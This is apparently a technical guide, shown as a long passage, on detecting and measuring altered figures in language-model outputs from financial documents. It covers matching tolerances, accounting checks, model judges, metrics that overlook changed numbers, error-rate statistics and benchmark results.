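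To allow for rounding, the software checks that the output differs from the source by no more than half a unit in the output's last place. If the source figure is £6.238 million, an output of £6.2 million passes because the difference of £0.038 million is below the limit of £0.05 million, while £6.3 million fails because it differs by £0.062 million. Round numbers are ambiguous under this rule, because "£50 million" may be rounded to the nearest million or to the nearest ten million.

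The net debt is the easiest to repair because the source gives only one figure for it. Software can restore the pound sign, unless the user asked for euros and the amount needs converting. The tax sentence could be corrected by changing either the amount to £1.4 million or the year to 2024. The source has no equipment figure to restore, so a person has to check whether the amount appears elsewhere in the company's report, or delete the sentence.

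Step 5 is the hardest to automate. In the source, no year appears next to "£1.4 million", so a reader infers 2025 from the opening sentence. A program that looked only at the nearest words would find "2024". Tables are easier because their headings name the item and period. *FinGround* (2026), a system for checking financial answers, looks for a table cell that matches the value, unit, period and entity exactly.

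*Towards automating Numerical Consistency Checks in Financial Reports* (Hillebrand, Deußer et al., 2022) describes a system that links figures in ordinary sentences of German financial reports to the same items in the balance sheet and the profit and loss statement. Its F1 score was 73.00%, so it missed or wrongly made a considerable number of links, although a large auditing firm was already introducing it to assist its auditors. Current models may well do better.

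### False alarms and false passes

The procedure can fail in two ways. The first is a false alarm, which rejects a correct figure, usually because the model rounded, converted or calculated it. "Revenue rose by £6.6 million" is correct for the example, but £6.6 million does not appear in the source. Most of the unmatched figures in Claude 2.0's summaries of annual reports were false alarms.

A false pass occurs when the check accepts a wrong figure because the same amount appears elsewhere in the source, as with the £1.1 million tax charge. This is more likely in long documents, especially for short figures. An annual report probably contains "5%" somewhere, but it is unlikely to contain "2,383.44%" by chance.

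A wider tolerance reduces false alarms but lets more errors through. Published systems use widely different tolerances. The table applies three of them to £48.3 million, where the widest is about 48 times the narrowest. The first two systems use their tolerances for recalculated figures.

| System | Tolerance | Accepted range |
|---|---|---|
| *VeriFin* | Half a unit in the source's last place | £48.25 million to £48.35 million |
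| *FinGround* | 0.5% | £48.06 million to £48.54 million |
| Composite Hallucination Index | 5% | £45.89 million to £50.72 million |

The last of these comes from Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, who score summaries separately for errors in names, relationships and quantities, then combine the three scores. The quantity score accepts a figure if it matches in any of four ways:

- **Exact:** the values are equal after normalisation, so "2,500" matches "2.5K".
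- **Approximate:** the values are within 5% of each other.
- **Derived:** the figure follows from others by arithmetic, as when two quarters add up to a half-year total.
- **Temporal:** two expressions give the same date, such as "last Tuesday" and the date itself.

Each figure also has a context anchor, the phrase or name it belongs to, but the software uses the anchor only to choose among several numerical matches. In the example, £1.1 million matches only the 2024 tax charge, so it would pass without the software comparing the years. None of the four modes, as described, requires the currencies to match either.

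Combining the approximate and derived modes can make the check very weak. The six amounts in the example source form 15 pairs, which give 30 sums and differences. If a checker accepted anything within 5% of a source amount or of one of these results, every amount from £39 million to £57 million would pass. Many of the calculations would be meaningless, such as net debt minus the tax charge, which would match an invented figure of £11.0 million. Derived matches need a specific formula, such as revenue this year minus revenue last year.

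The scoring formula has problems of its own. It compares the figures in the source, a human-written reference summary and the generated summary:

quantity score = (e^A + e^B) ÷ (e^A + e^B + e^C + e^D + e^E)

A is the overlap among all three texts, and B is the overlap between the two summaries. C is the share of generated figures that neither of the other texts contains, D is the overlap between the source and the generated summary, and E is meant to reflect omissions. Higher scores should mean fewer errors, but D lowers the score when more figures match the source. If all three texts contain the same figures, the score is only 0.50. If the source and the other summary contain the same figures but the generated summary contains none of them, the score is 0.30. The formula cannot produce a score above 0.64, although one of the paper's examples reports 0.95.

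Katwe and colleagues used rank correlation to compare their scores with human ratings of 1,600 news summaries from 16 systems. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship.

| Score | Ranking the 16 systems | Ranking individual summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity score alone | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Composite Hallucination Index | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| MiniCheck, which tests whether the source supports each sentence | 0.41 | 0.38 |

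The composite may help someone choose between summarisation systems, but neither it nor the quantity score can show whether a particular summary is right. The system rankings also used average ratings that included fluency and relevance. The quantity score's correlation with ratings of factual consistency alone was only 0.07 across systems.

### Replacing a wrong figure

Software can generate several outputs and keep the one whose figures best fit the source, instead of correcting a bad output. Zhao, Cohen and Webber (2020) applied this to one-sentence summaries of BBC articles in *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*. Their summarisers used beam search, which develops several likely outputs at once. A separate network, HERMAN, then scored how well the article supported the quantities in each candidate, and the system kept the highest-scoring summary.

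HERMAN was trained on human-written summaries as correct examples and on altered copies as incorrect ones. The altered copies had quantities replaced with others of the same type from the article, such as one date with another. HERMAN distinguished correct from altered summaries with 80.1% accuracy.

This training data represents misplaced figures from the article better than invented ones. Although 55% of the BBC summaries contain a quantity, fewer than 16% of those in the test set contain one that also appears in the article. The altered figures, however, always came from the article, so HERMAN may have learned to treat a figure's presence there as a sign of error.

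With BART, the strongest of three summarisers, only 17.3% of the original first choices stayed first after re-ranking. Re-ranking raised the share of summary words that also occurred in the human-written version from 41.5% to 43.5%, but choosing the shortest candidate raised it to 47.0%. These results don't measure whether the figures in the summaries were correct.

Three volunteers compared 37 pairs of summaries that were very similar except for one quantity. All three agreed on 19 pairs, preferring the re-ranked summary in 12 and the original in 7. If re-ranking made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about 18% of the time. The other 18 pairs split evenly.

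Some of the choices show why the verdict was so mixed:

| Article | Original summary | Re-ranked summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1,440 cuts to savings rates last year | more than 1,500 | more than 1,000 |
| Tax rises from 6% to 9.5% | up by 9% | up by 9.5% |
| Girl aged three | three-year-old | six-year-old |
| Shares fell more than 5% | fell 6% | fell 7% |

Re-ranking removed an error in the first row but introduced one in the third. In the second row both summaries are wrong, since the tax rose by 3.5 percentage points. The re-ranked summary gives the new rate, 9.5%, as the size of the increase, so a search for "9.5%" in the source still finds a match. For at least 21 of the 37 pairs, two or more volunteers judged both summaries equally unfaithful. Re-ranking cannot help when every candidate contains a wrong figure.

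For extraction, software can replace the whole generated span with text from the source. Fajcik, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *IDIAPers @ Causal News Corpus 2022*, trained T5 to write out causes and effects from news sentences. When the output did not occur in the sentence, software replaced it with the most similar continuous stretch of that sentence, measured by F1 over shared tokens. The matching took 0.025 seconds per sentence, compared with 1.46 seconds for generation.

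If T5 wrote "Net debt fell to €12.4 million" where the source has "£12.4 million", five of the six words would match, for an F1 of 0.83. The shorter source phrase "Net debt fell to" would score 0.80 because it omits two of the generated words. The full source phrase scores higher, so using it would restore the pound sign.

The method fails, however, when the wrong figure comes last. Suppose the source has "reaching $40.83" and the model writes "reaching $48.03". The full phrase shares one of two words, for an F1 of 0.50. The word "reaching" alone scores 0.67, so the software would choose it and lose the figure. This happens with spans of any length if the figure counts as one word. For an n-word span whose only error is the last word:

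F1 with the figure = (n − 1) ÷ n

F1 without the figure = (n − 1) ÷ (n − 0.5)

The second value is always higher. A developer could prevent this by requiring the replacement to contain as many figures as the original. Financial notices that repeat one template for several companies are also a risk, because the closest match to a corrupted span may be a sentence about another company. Fajcik and colleagues do not report how often the replacement was correct.

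### Accounting checks

Some errors become visible when software compares figures with each other. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) lists checks for common documents, including:

- invoice total = subtotal + tax + fees − discount
- closing balance = opening balance + credits − debits + adjustments
- net pay = gross pay − deductions + additions

Company accounts allow more. Assets must equal liabilities plus equity, and the closing cash in the cash flow statement should normally equal the cash on the balance sheet. XBRL US's *Financial Statement Tables Calculation Check of Required Context* (2021) is an automated rule that looks for inconsistent calculations in the main financial statements. A percentage change is easy to recompute as well:

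percentage change = (new amount − old amount) ÷ old amount

For the revenue in the example, this gives (48.3 − 41.7) ÷ 41.7, or 15.8%. But both amounts are rounded, so the true figures could be anywhere from 48.25 to 48.35 and from 41.65 to 41.75. The growth rate could therefore be anywhere from 15.6% to 16.1%. A checker that accepted only 15.8% would wrongly flag 16.0% as an error if the company had calculated it from its unrounded accounts.

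Totals have the same problem. Two divisions with profits of £1.44 million each earn £2.88 million together, but a report that rounds to one decimal place would show £1.4 million twice and a total of £2.9 million. XBRL International's *Calculations 1.1*, a standard for checking digital reports, treats each rounded figure as a range, so £1.4 million means £1.35 million to £1.45 million. The organisation's *Requirements for Calculations 1.1* counts a calculation as consistent if the range for the reported total overlaps the range for the calculated one. Here the parts add up to between £2.7 million and £2.9 million, and the reported total covers £2.85 million to £2.95 million, so the check passes.

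These checks can catch role errors that a search of the source would miss. If a model reported the 2024 tax charge for 2025, profit before tax minus tax would no longer equal profit after tax. The checks cannot catch a mistake that affects every amount equally. If a model changes all the millions in a table to billions, or all the pounds to euros, the totals and percentages remain consistent. A check can also fail because of a mistake in the source, so software should run the same check on the source first.

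The choice of rules matters as much as the arithmetic. Panda (2026), in *FINVERBENCH*, planted 1,942 single errors in the accounts of 43 large American companies and tested a rule-based program on them. With 15 rules, the program raised no false alarms but found only 52.8% of the errors. With 30 rules, it found every error but also flagged every correct set of accounts. Some of the extra rules compared a total with only the parts included in the data, such as total investment spending with spending on equipment.

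*VeriFin*, by Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), looks up the amounts it needs in a company's XBRL data and recalculates the answer. It takes the formula from the question, the filing or a list of standard definitions, so an error in the model's reasoning cannot affect the check. If it cannot establish the amounts or the formula, it neither accepts nor rejects the answer. Its rejections are less reliable than its acceptances. In one case, it compared a correct answer for 2025 with data for 2026.

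### Whether a second language model can do the checking

A language model can process ordinary prose without a list of formulas, but GPT-3.5 had approved the false Auris Medical figures. Hall and colleagues tested whether *VeriFin* made fewer such mistakes than a language model judging the same answers. The table covers answers to three sets of questions about company reports.

| Answers from | Question set | Wrong answers the judge accepted | Wrong answers *VeriFin* accepted | Correct answers *VeriFin* rejected | No decision from *VeriFin* |
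|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | XBRLFiling (600) | 87 | 0 | 63 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | XBRLFiling (600) | 1 | 0 | 37 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | FinanceBench (67) | 9 | 0 | 6 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | TAT-DQA (403) | 31 | 0 | 28 | 80 |

The published rates imply that GPT-5.5 gave ten wrong answers on FinanceBench and that the judge accepted nine of them. *VeriFin* accepted none, but it left almost a third of the questions undecided. Its good results on XBRLFiling are also partly due to the questions, which Hall and colleagues built from the kind of XBRL formulas that *VeriFin* uses.

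Panda instead asked language models to decide whether a company's balance sheet, income statement and cash flow statement were consistent with one another, with no separate source to check them against. The main test used 43 correct sets of statements and 62 in which Panda had changed one amount by anywhere from 0.5% to 20% or more. Panda instructed all 14 models to work through the same list of accounting relationships.

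| Checker | Errors detected | Correct statements flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Program with 15 rules | 51.6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.1% | 83.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% |
| Seven others, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

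Seven of the models flagged everything, so their perfect detection rate doesn't show that they can identify errors. Panda examined GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms and found that the arithmetic was usually right, but the model had wrongly assumed that the statements listed every item. For Cisco, for example, it added cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion and reported a conflict with total current assets of $35.0 billion. The statement had omitted the other current assets. The instructions may have encouraged this mistake by listing simplified sums for the models to check.

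Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score is also misleading because decimals gave away some of the planted errors, such as $534.66 million in a statement that otherwise used whole millions. After Panda rounded the altered amounts, the model's detection rate fell to 79.0%, still with no false alarms. Two later Claude models flagged every correct statement, so a user who upgrades the checking model has to test the new one.

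*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, August 2026) reports a broader test with 973 mostly Chinese financial documents and 4,123 planted errors of 15 kinds. The models had to identify the faulty sentence and name the kind of error. GPT-4o had the highest overall F1, at 48.3%, followed by Qwen3-14B at 43.2%. The table shows the three kinds most relevant to figures.

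| Kind of error | GPT-4o: errors detected | GPT-4o: flags that were right | Qwen3-14B: errors detected | Qwen3-14B: flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | 90% | 74% | 62% | 79% |
| Different values in different passages | 60% | 9% | 23% | 18% |
| Wrong calculation | 22% | 6% | 13% | 43% |

Unit errors were much easier to detect than conflicting values or wrong totals, probably because "180 hours" for a construction project looks wrong by itself, while a model has to connect several numbers to find the other two. About nine in ten of GPT-4o's reports of conflicting values were counted as wrong, including any that found a real error but gave it the wrong label. GPT-4o may have had an advantage in detection because He and colleagues had used it to create and filter the errors.

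Two finance students checked 100 of the documents and reached an F1 of 63.6%. They missed many errors, but more than 80% of their flags were right. The main tests of the GPT models date from May 2025, so the results are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. On a small English set, the newer GPT-5 detected 50.0% of the errors, and 57.3% of its flags were right.

Checking is easier for a model if software first finds the matching amounts and the model only has to compare what they describe. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this part of the task in *Same-Number Citation Swaps*. They asked GPT-4.1-mini each of 96 questions about financial reports twice and had it cite the table cell or passage behind every number. In 27 of the 192 answers, the result was right but a citation did not support it.

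A second model, Jev, then estimated the probability that the citations supported each answer. Xu and colleagues accepted an answer if this probability was at least 0.8. They compared Jev with a simple program that checked whether the number appeared at the cited place.

| Checker | Answers accepted | With valid citations | With wrong citations | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that matches the number | 154 | 151 | 2 | 1 |
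| Jev | 146 | 145 | 1 | 0 |

Jev added little here, so the group constructed cases in which matching the number could not expose a wrong citation. One question was how Intel's shares had performed against a technology index in 2010. The index stood at 191 in both 2010 and 2011, so a citation could point to the wrong year and still match the number. Jev accepted four of the first six wrong citations of this type.

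On 36 new pages, an outside reviewer judged which citations were valid. Jev accepted only 2 of 15 wrong sets of citations but did not approve 25 of 53 valid sets. Repeating the column heading beside each cited number eliminated the two false passes, but Jev still did not approve 24 of the valid sets.

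## Measuring how often figures are changed

Checking an output can catch its errors, but choosing a model also requires knowing how often it gets figures wrong. Most of the commonly used scores don't measure this, because they compare whole texts and give numbers little more weight than other words.

Two extractions from da Silva and colleagues show the problem. One is the Auris Medical extraction. The other is an earnings forecast that human annotators accepted with one word added and four dropped. The F1 score for shared words is:

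F1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the reference + words in the output)

| Extraction | Human verdict | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auris Medical, both figures wrong | Invalid | 0 | 26 ÷ 30 = 0.87 |
| Earnings forecast, wording slightly changed | Valid | 0 | 26 ÷ 31 = 0.84 |

Both extractions score zero on exact match, and the false one scores higher on F1. When the cause and the effect are scored separately and averaged, the false extraction scores slightly lower than the other, at 0.85 compared with 0.87.

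### Scores that stay high when a number changes

BERTScore, a popular alternative to counting shared words, compares meanings. It matches each token in one sentence to the token in the other with the most similar vector, then averages these similarities. *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "The company reported a 2% revenue increase" and the same sentence with 20% instead. BERTScore rates their similarity at 0.97, where 1 is the maximum.

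The score is high largely because it is an average over tokens. The sentence has about eight tokens, counting the percent sign. If the other seven matched perfectly, a similarity of 0.76 between "2" and "20" would give a score of 0.97. In a passage of 100 tokens, the same change would give a score of 0.998.

A larger change does not reliably lower the score either. "Revenue increased by 4%" scored 0.964 against the same sentence with 3.56%, and 0.976 against the version with 40%. Huang's group points out that the tokenizer splits 3.56 into three tokens, while 4 and 40 are single tokens that share a digit.

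To test this more widely, the group took 9,227 sentences from social media, financial news and company filings and changed one number at a time. Some changes were random, and others followed rules, such as multiplying by ten or adding a decimal place. The paper's introduction gives the dataset's size as 19,578 sentence pairs, but its table of the finished data lists 38,381 combinations of a sentence, a number and a type of change, many with nine altered versions each.

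The group used two protocols. The anchor-based protocol compares altered versions of a sentence with the original, and versions whose number is closer to the original should score higher. The cross-pair protocol takes two different sentences, each paired with one altered version, and the pair with the smaller numerical change should score higher. The table gives the results for the standard version of BERTScore.

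| Test | Random changes | Rule-based changes | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor-based: closest version scores above the farthest | 92.1% | 83.1% | 50% |
| Anchor-based: order of all versions (rank correlation) | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Cross-pair: smaller change scores higher | 67.3% | 48.2% | 50% |

A version based on FinBERT, a model further trained on financial text, did almost as badly. Its accuracy was never more than about one percentage point higher.

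The cross-pair result looks worse than it probably is, because the protocol measures changes in absolute terms. It treats a change from $1,000 to $1,010 as larger than one from $1 to $9, though a sensible score could rank them the other way. Some rules also rewrite a quantity without changing it, such as "1 week" to "7 days". But for extraction, the ranking matters less than the 0.97. A passing score high enough to reject a tenfold error would also reject many harmless rewordings.

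Other software represents a whole sentence by a single vector, called an embedding, and compares the vectors. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested 13 embedding models on EmbedNum-1K, a dataset of 1,000 questions such as "Which stocks have a P/E ratio above 200?" Each question has two answers that differ only in the number, such as 220 and 180. A model gets a question right if its vector for the question is closer to the vector for the correct answer than to the vector for the wrong one. The average accuracy was 54%, and guessing would give 50%.

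Accuracy depended on how the group wrote the numbers:

| Format | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Decimal below one | 0.8 | 61.6% |
| Percentage | 8% | 59.7% |
| One digit | 8 | 55.9% |
| Whole number up to 999 | 235 | 51.9% |
| Two decimal places | 8.67 | 51.1% |
| Four digits with a comma | 3,035 | 50.5% |

Accuracy fell as the number of significant digits rose, so amounts such as $75.00 and 2,383.44% resemble the formats with the worst results. One model, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, answered 67% of the "above" questions and 35% of the "below" questions correctly, which suggests it tended to favour the larger number whatever the question. The task is harder than detecting a changed figure because it requires comparing a number with a threshold. But when Deng and colleagues used one of the models to compare full sentences whose numbers differed by one, most similarity scores were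 close to 1, so a small change in a figure would hardly affect the score.

Translation researchers had found the same weakness earlier. *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2022) reports that changing a number affected COMET, a metric trained on human ratings, much less than changing a random noun. BLEU and chrF++, which count shared words or characters, were more sensitive to numbers than to nouns. In *BLEU Meets COMET*, Glushkova, Zerva and Martins (2023) combined the two approaches by giving trained metrics extra information, such as word-level tags, which made them better at penalising critical errors.

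Tables have the same problem. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 459-cell table that scored 98.7 out of 100 on an earlier metric despite having ten wrong numbers. A table with its rows and columns swapped scored 13.2 on the same metric.

### Scores that reject harmless wording

Exact match catches every changed digit, but it also rejects an extraction that omits "currently" or adds "the". To find out how often this matters, da Silva and colleagues compared several automatic scores with their annotators' judgments of extractions by GPT-3.5 and FLAN-T5. One of the scores came from their own trained evaluator, a small classifier that labels an extraction valid or invalid based on the source and the reference answer.

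The table gives their results on FCR, a dataset of causal statements. Agreement is the share of extractions on which the score matched the people's verdict. Correlation applies to scores on a continuous scale, and a correlation of 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

| Score | Agreement, FLAN-T5 | Agreement, GPT-3.5 | Correlation, FLAN-T5 | Correlation, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 55.6% | 72.0% | – | – |
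| GPT-3.5 as judge | 64.9% | 35.9% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 as judge, with self-consistency | 85.6% | 77.9% | – | – |
| F1 | – | – | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| BERTScore | – | – | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Sentence embeddings | – | – | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Trained evaluator | 94.1% | 86.3% | 0.87 | 0.73 |

Self-consistency means generating several verdicts and taking the most common one.

The comparison disadvantages exact match because the group removed all extractions that equalled the reference before people judged the rest. If the extractions in the table were filtered the same way, exact match would have marked every one invalid. Its 55.6% agreement with people would then mean that they accepted the other 44.4% of FLAN-T5's extractions despite their different wording. GPT-3.5's judgements matched people's on only 35.9% of its own extractions when it was asked once, which is worse than rejecting them all.

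The group then used the evaluator to retrain FLAN-T5 by reinforcement learning. FLAN-T5 wrote an extraction, the evaluator scored it, and the training software adjusted FLAN-T5 to make high-scoring extractions more likely. On FinCausal, the results were:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 78.5% | 88.6% |
| Extractions the evaluator accepted | 81.1% | 84.4% |
| Exact match | 66.6% | 64.7% |
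| Accepted without an exact match (by subtraction) | 14.5% | 19.7% |

Exact match rose on the other two datasets and fell only on FinCausal, which the annotators had built around quantified facts. The extractions in the last row may be harmless rewordings, or some may contain false figures that the evaluator missed. The paper gives no separate rate for wrong numbers, so it is unclear from the results whether retraining made numeric corruption more or less common.

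The higher evaluator score is also weak evidence of improvement, because the same evaluator supplied the reward. It disagreed with people on about 8% of FinCausal extractions, which is more than the 3.3-point gain. People also agreed with each other less on FinCausal, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51, compared with 0.75 and 0.84 on the other datasets (0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement).

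### Counting figures apart from words

A tester can avoid both faults by scoring the wording separately and giving each required figure one of four outcomes: correct, corrupted, role error or omitted. Invented figures need their own count because they don't correspond to any required figure. The tester can use the matching procedure from the previous section for a first pass.

Suppose a model has to extract 20 figures from each of 50 reports, or 1,000 in all. The hypothetical results below show why we should calculate a separate rate for each outcome.

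| Outcome | Figures | Rate | Reports affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 962 | 96.2% of required figures | – |
| Corrupted | 6 | 0.6% of the 980 figures written | 4 of 50 |
| Role error | 12 | 1.2% of the 980 figures written | 9 of 50 |
| Omitted | 20 | 2.0% of required figures | 2 of 50 |

A reader given only the overall accuracy of 96.2% could not tell that all the omissions came from two reports, where the model might have stopped halfway, or that role errors were twice as common as corrupted figures.

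Precision and recall partly measure how often a model changes figures. In *StructText*, Kashyap, Shirai and colleagues (2025) had a model write short reports from tables, then compared the numbers in each report with those in its table. Precision was the share of the report's numbers that occurred in the table, and recall was the share of the table's numbers that occurred in the report. For company filings, precision was 94.1% and recall 92.4%. A corrupted figure lowers both scores, because the report then contains a number that isn't in the table and lacks one that is. Omitting a figure also lowers recall, so the two scores don't separate corruption from omission.

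The comparison also allowed a difference of 0.1%, which is a large sum for a big company. One example gives Apple's revenue as $265,595,000,000. A report that said $265,395,000,000 would pass, although the wrong digit makes the figure $200 million too low. For copied figures, the tolerance should be zero unless the request allowed rounding.

Kashyap and colleagues also did not check what each number described. Without that check, many misleading answers can go undetected. In exploratory runs for *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026), a study of ambiguous financial questions, 31 of 35 misleading answers passed a check that every quoted percentage appeared in the data supplied to the model. *ParseBench-2* avoids this problem in tables by comparing the row label, column label and value together. If Europe's revenue for 2024 is 901, the same number under 2023 counts as an error.

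Omissions can make a model look more accurate than it is. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small 2023 model, to write financial summaries and measured how many contained an unsupported currency amount. The share was 82.5% after training on 1,000 examples and 64.6% after 3,500 of the same kind. Part of the apparent improvement came from summaries that repeated one sentence until they reached the length limit, which left less room for false amounts.

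Automatic detection can also overcount changed figures. Li and Liu used a program meant to flag currency amounts that the source did not support. It flagged 35% of the original model's summaries of real filings that contained amounts, but they attribute these flags to amounts the model had copied correctly.

When errors are rare, even a fairly good detection program can give a misleading error rate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 figures are wrong, and the program flags 90% of the wrong figures and 2% of the correct ones. It flags 90 wrong figures and 198 correct ones, so the measured error rate is 2.9% when the true rate is 1%. A person should therefore review every flagged figure and a random sample of the others to estimate how many errors the program missed.

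Testers can check a scoring program before using it by planting known errors in correct outputs. Doulcet and colleagues made one change to each output and specified how far its score should fall. A changed amount had to lower the score by at least ten points out of 100, while a harmless change of notation had to leave it the same. In one test they inserted a decimal point, for example turning 35 into 3.5. Their program treated such changes as rewording, so only 56% of the 45 tables lost enough points. After they corrected the rule, 98% did.

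The group works for LlamaIndex, which sells the parser that the group ranked first, but a tester can use the method without relying on the ranking. A tester can also change the severity levels. The group classes a wrong unit as critical and a missing currency sign as one level less serious, but in a ledger with several currencies, both errors would corrupt the figures.

A language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, also judged paired outputs. It usually preferred a correct output to a faulty one. When both were faulty, it chose the one with the more serious error in 29% of comparisons. The test used one page per error type and one judgment per comparison, so the percentage is approximate.

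### Choosing the test documents

A random sample of a user's own documents gives the best estimate of the overall rate, but it may contain few of the figures a model is most likely to change. A tester should add examples of long numbers, negative amounts in parentheses, tables in thousands or millions, and rare currencies such as the kuna, which the speech systems misread.

These extra examples need separate results, because they would otherwise raise the overall rate. Suppose a model corrupts 0.1% of ordinary figures and 4% of figures in rare currencies. A test with equal numbers of each would give 2.05%. If rare currencies make up 5% of the figures in real use, the expected rate is:

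0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 4% = 0.295%

Well-known figures cause the opposite problem, since a model may give the right answer from memory without reading the source correctly. *Profit Mirage* (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3 about financial markets between January 2022 and June 2023. They averaged 85.37% accuracy on questions about prices, such as a share's closing price on a given day. In *MemTrial* (2026), every model tested could recall investment returns when given only a date, provided the date fell before the end of its training data (its knowledge cutoff). The models recalled hardly any later returns.

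Neither study tested extraction, but both show that correct answers about published figures can overstate how well a model copies. Documents from after the cutoff avoid the problem until a newer model's training data includes them. A longer-lasting fix is to replace the published figures, as in the earlier memory test, along with any totals and percentages that depend on them. If revenue changes but the stated growth rate does not, the document contradicts itself, and the model may alter a figure to make the two agree.

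Fine-tuning can itself make a model memorize figures. One of Li and Liu's fine-tuned models wrote "USD 3.3 billion" in 37% of its summaries, regardless of the source. Listing the most frequent wrong figures across all outputs would expose a pattern like this, which a tester might miss when reviewing one document at a time.

### From figures to documents

A low error rate per figure can still mean that many documents contain an error. If p is the chance that a figure is wrong, n is the number of figures in a document, and errors are independent:

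chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model changes 0.1% of figures, the chance that it changes at least one in a document with 500 figures is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. The table gives the chance for other rates and lengths.

| Error rate per figure | 10 figures | 100 figures | 500 figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39.4% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.3% |

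For 95% of 500-figure documents to be free of errors, the error rate per figure would need to be about 0.01%, or one wrong figure in 10,000.

Errors are often not independent. A model that misreads "in thousands" at the top of a table may get every amount below it wrong. Suppose the rate is still 0.1%, but each mistake spoils 20 figures in the same document. Documents with 500 figures would still average 0.5 wrong figures each, but only about 2.5% of them would contain any. Counting the affected documents directly avoids assuming independence.

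### How many figures to check

If a tester checks 3,000 figures and finds no errors, the true rate may still be above zero. The usual upper bound is the rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.1%

The result therefore supports only the statement that the rate is below about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. A convenient approximation for a test with no errors is 3 ÷ n:

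| Figures checked, no errors found | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If the error rate were at its upper bound of 0.1% per figure, 39% of documents with 500 figures would contain at least one error. A perfect result on 3,000 figures therefore does not establish that long documents will usually be correct.

The calculation assumes that the figures are a random sample and that errors are independent. Three thousand figures from six long reports provide less information than the same number from 300 short ones, because a whole report may share one layout or currency. Checking the same report repeatedly adds little for the same reason. If the six reports are a random sample, the tester can count reports instead of figures. If none of the six contains an error, the upper bound on the share of faulty reports is again 39%, even if errors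 cluster within reports.

When a test does find errors, the error rate should be reported with a confidence interval. Li and Liu use the Wilson interval, which works well for rates close to zero. Three errors in 3,000 figures give a rate of 0.1%, with a 95% interval from 0.03% to 0.29%. Sproat and Jaitly found one error in 36 amounts of money in one of their speech tests, which gives a rate of 2.8%, with a 95% interval from 0.5% to 14%.

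To compare two models, a tester should run both on the same documents and count the figures that only one of them got wrong. Suppose the first model alone is wrong on nine figures and the second alone on three. If the models were equally reliable, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time, so the tester would need more figures to justify choosing one model over the other.

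## What tests on financial documents have found

Early tests on financial text scored whole phrases, so they give no error rate for figures. In the FinCausal results of 2022 and 2024 discussed earlier, a misplaced phrase boundary counted the same as a wrong price under exact match.

Most tests from 2025 and 2026 score individual figures or facts. Some only require a model to copy what it reads, while others require it to select the right figure from many or calculate a new one. A high score on copying is weak evidence that a model can select or calculate figures correctly.

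### Copying figures and names

Scanned reports often reach a model as page images, so the model has to recognise the characters before it can use them. *FINCRITICALED* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 systems on this step, including some models from 2026. Each system had to rewrite a page as HTML, which preserves the layout of tables. The 859 pages came mostly from legal documents such as credit agreements, and the rest from company filings, financial statements, transaction records and tax forms. Annotators marked 9,481 facts on them, including 2,930 numbers and 881 currency signs, units or words of scale such as "million".

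This is close to a pure copying test, since the system has nothing to choose or calculate. However, a wrong digit may come from misreading the image or from retyping it, and the output looks the same either way. On a page describing two classes of certificates backed by a pool of loans, GPT-4o changed the amount of the smaller class from $21,429,000 to $21,829,000, an increase of $400,000. It also changed the row label "Certificate rate" to "Interest rate", probably because the next label was "Interest paid".

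The table gives the share of numbers and of currency or scale markers that ten of the systems reproduced correctly.

| System | Numbers | Currency and scale |
|---|---|---|
| MinerU2.5 | 98.8% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6% | 97.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.2% | 97.7% |
| PP-OCRv5 | 95.7% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 87.7% | 86.1% |
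| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4o | 59.6% | 81.9% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 52.7% | 64.7% |

MinerU2.5, a small program built for reading documents, did best on numbers but got only about half of the currency and scale markers right. Someone choosing a system by number accuracy alone would therefore pick one that often fails to preserve whether an amount is in thousands or millions. Larger models were not always more accurate, as the Qwen model with 8 billion parameters copied numbers more accurately than the one with 397 billion.

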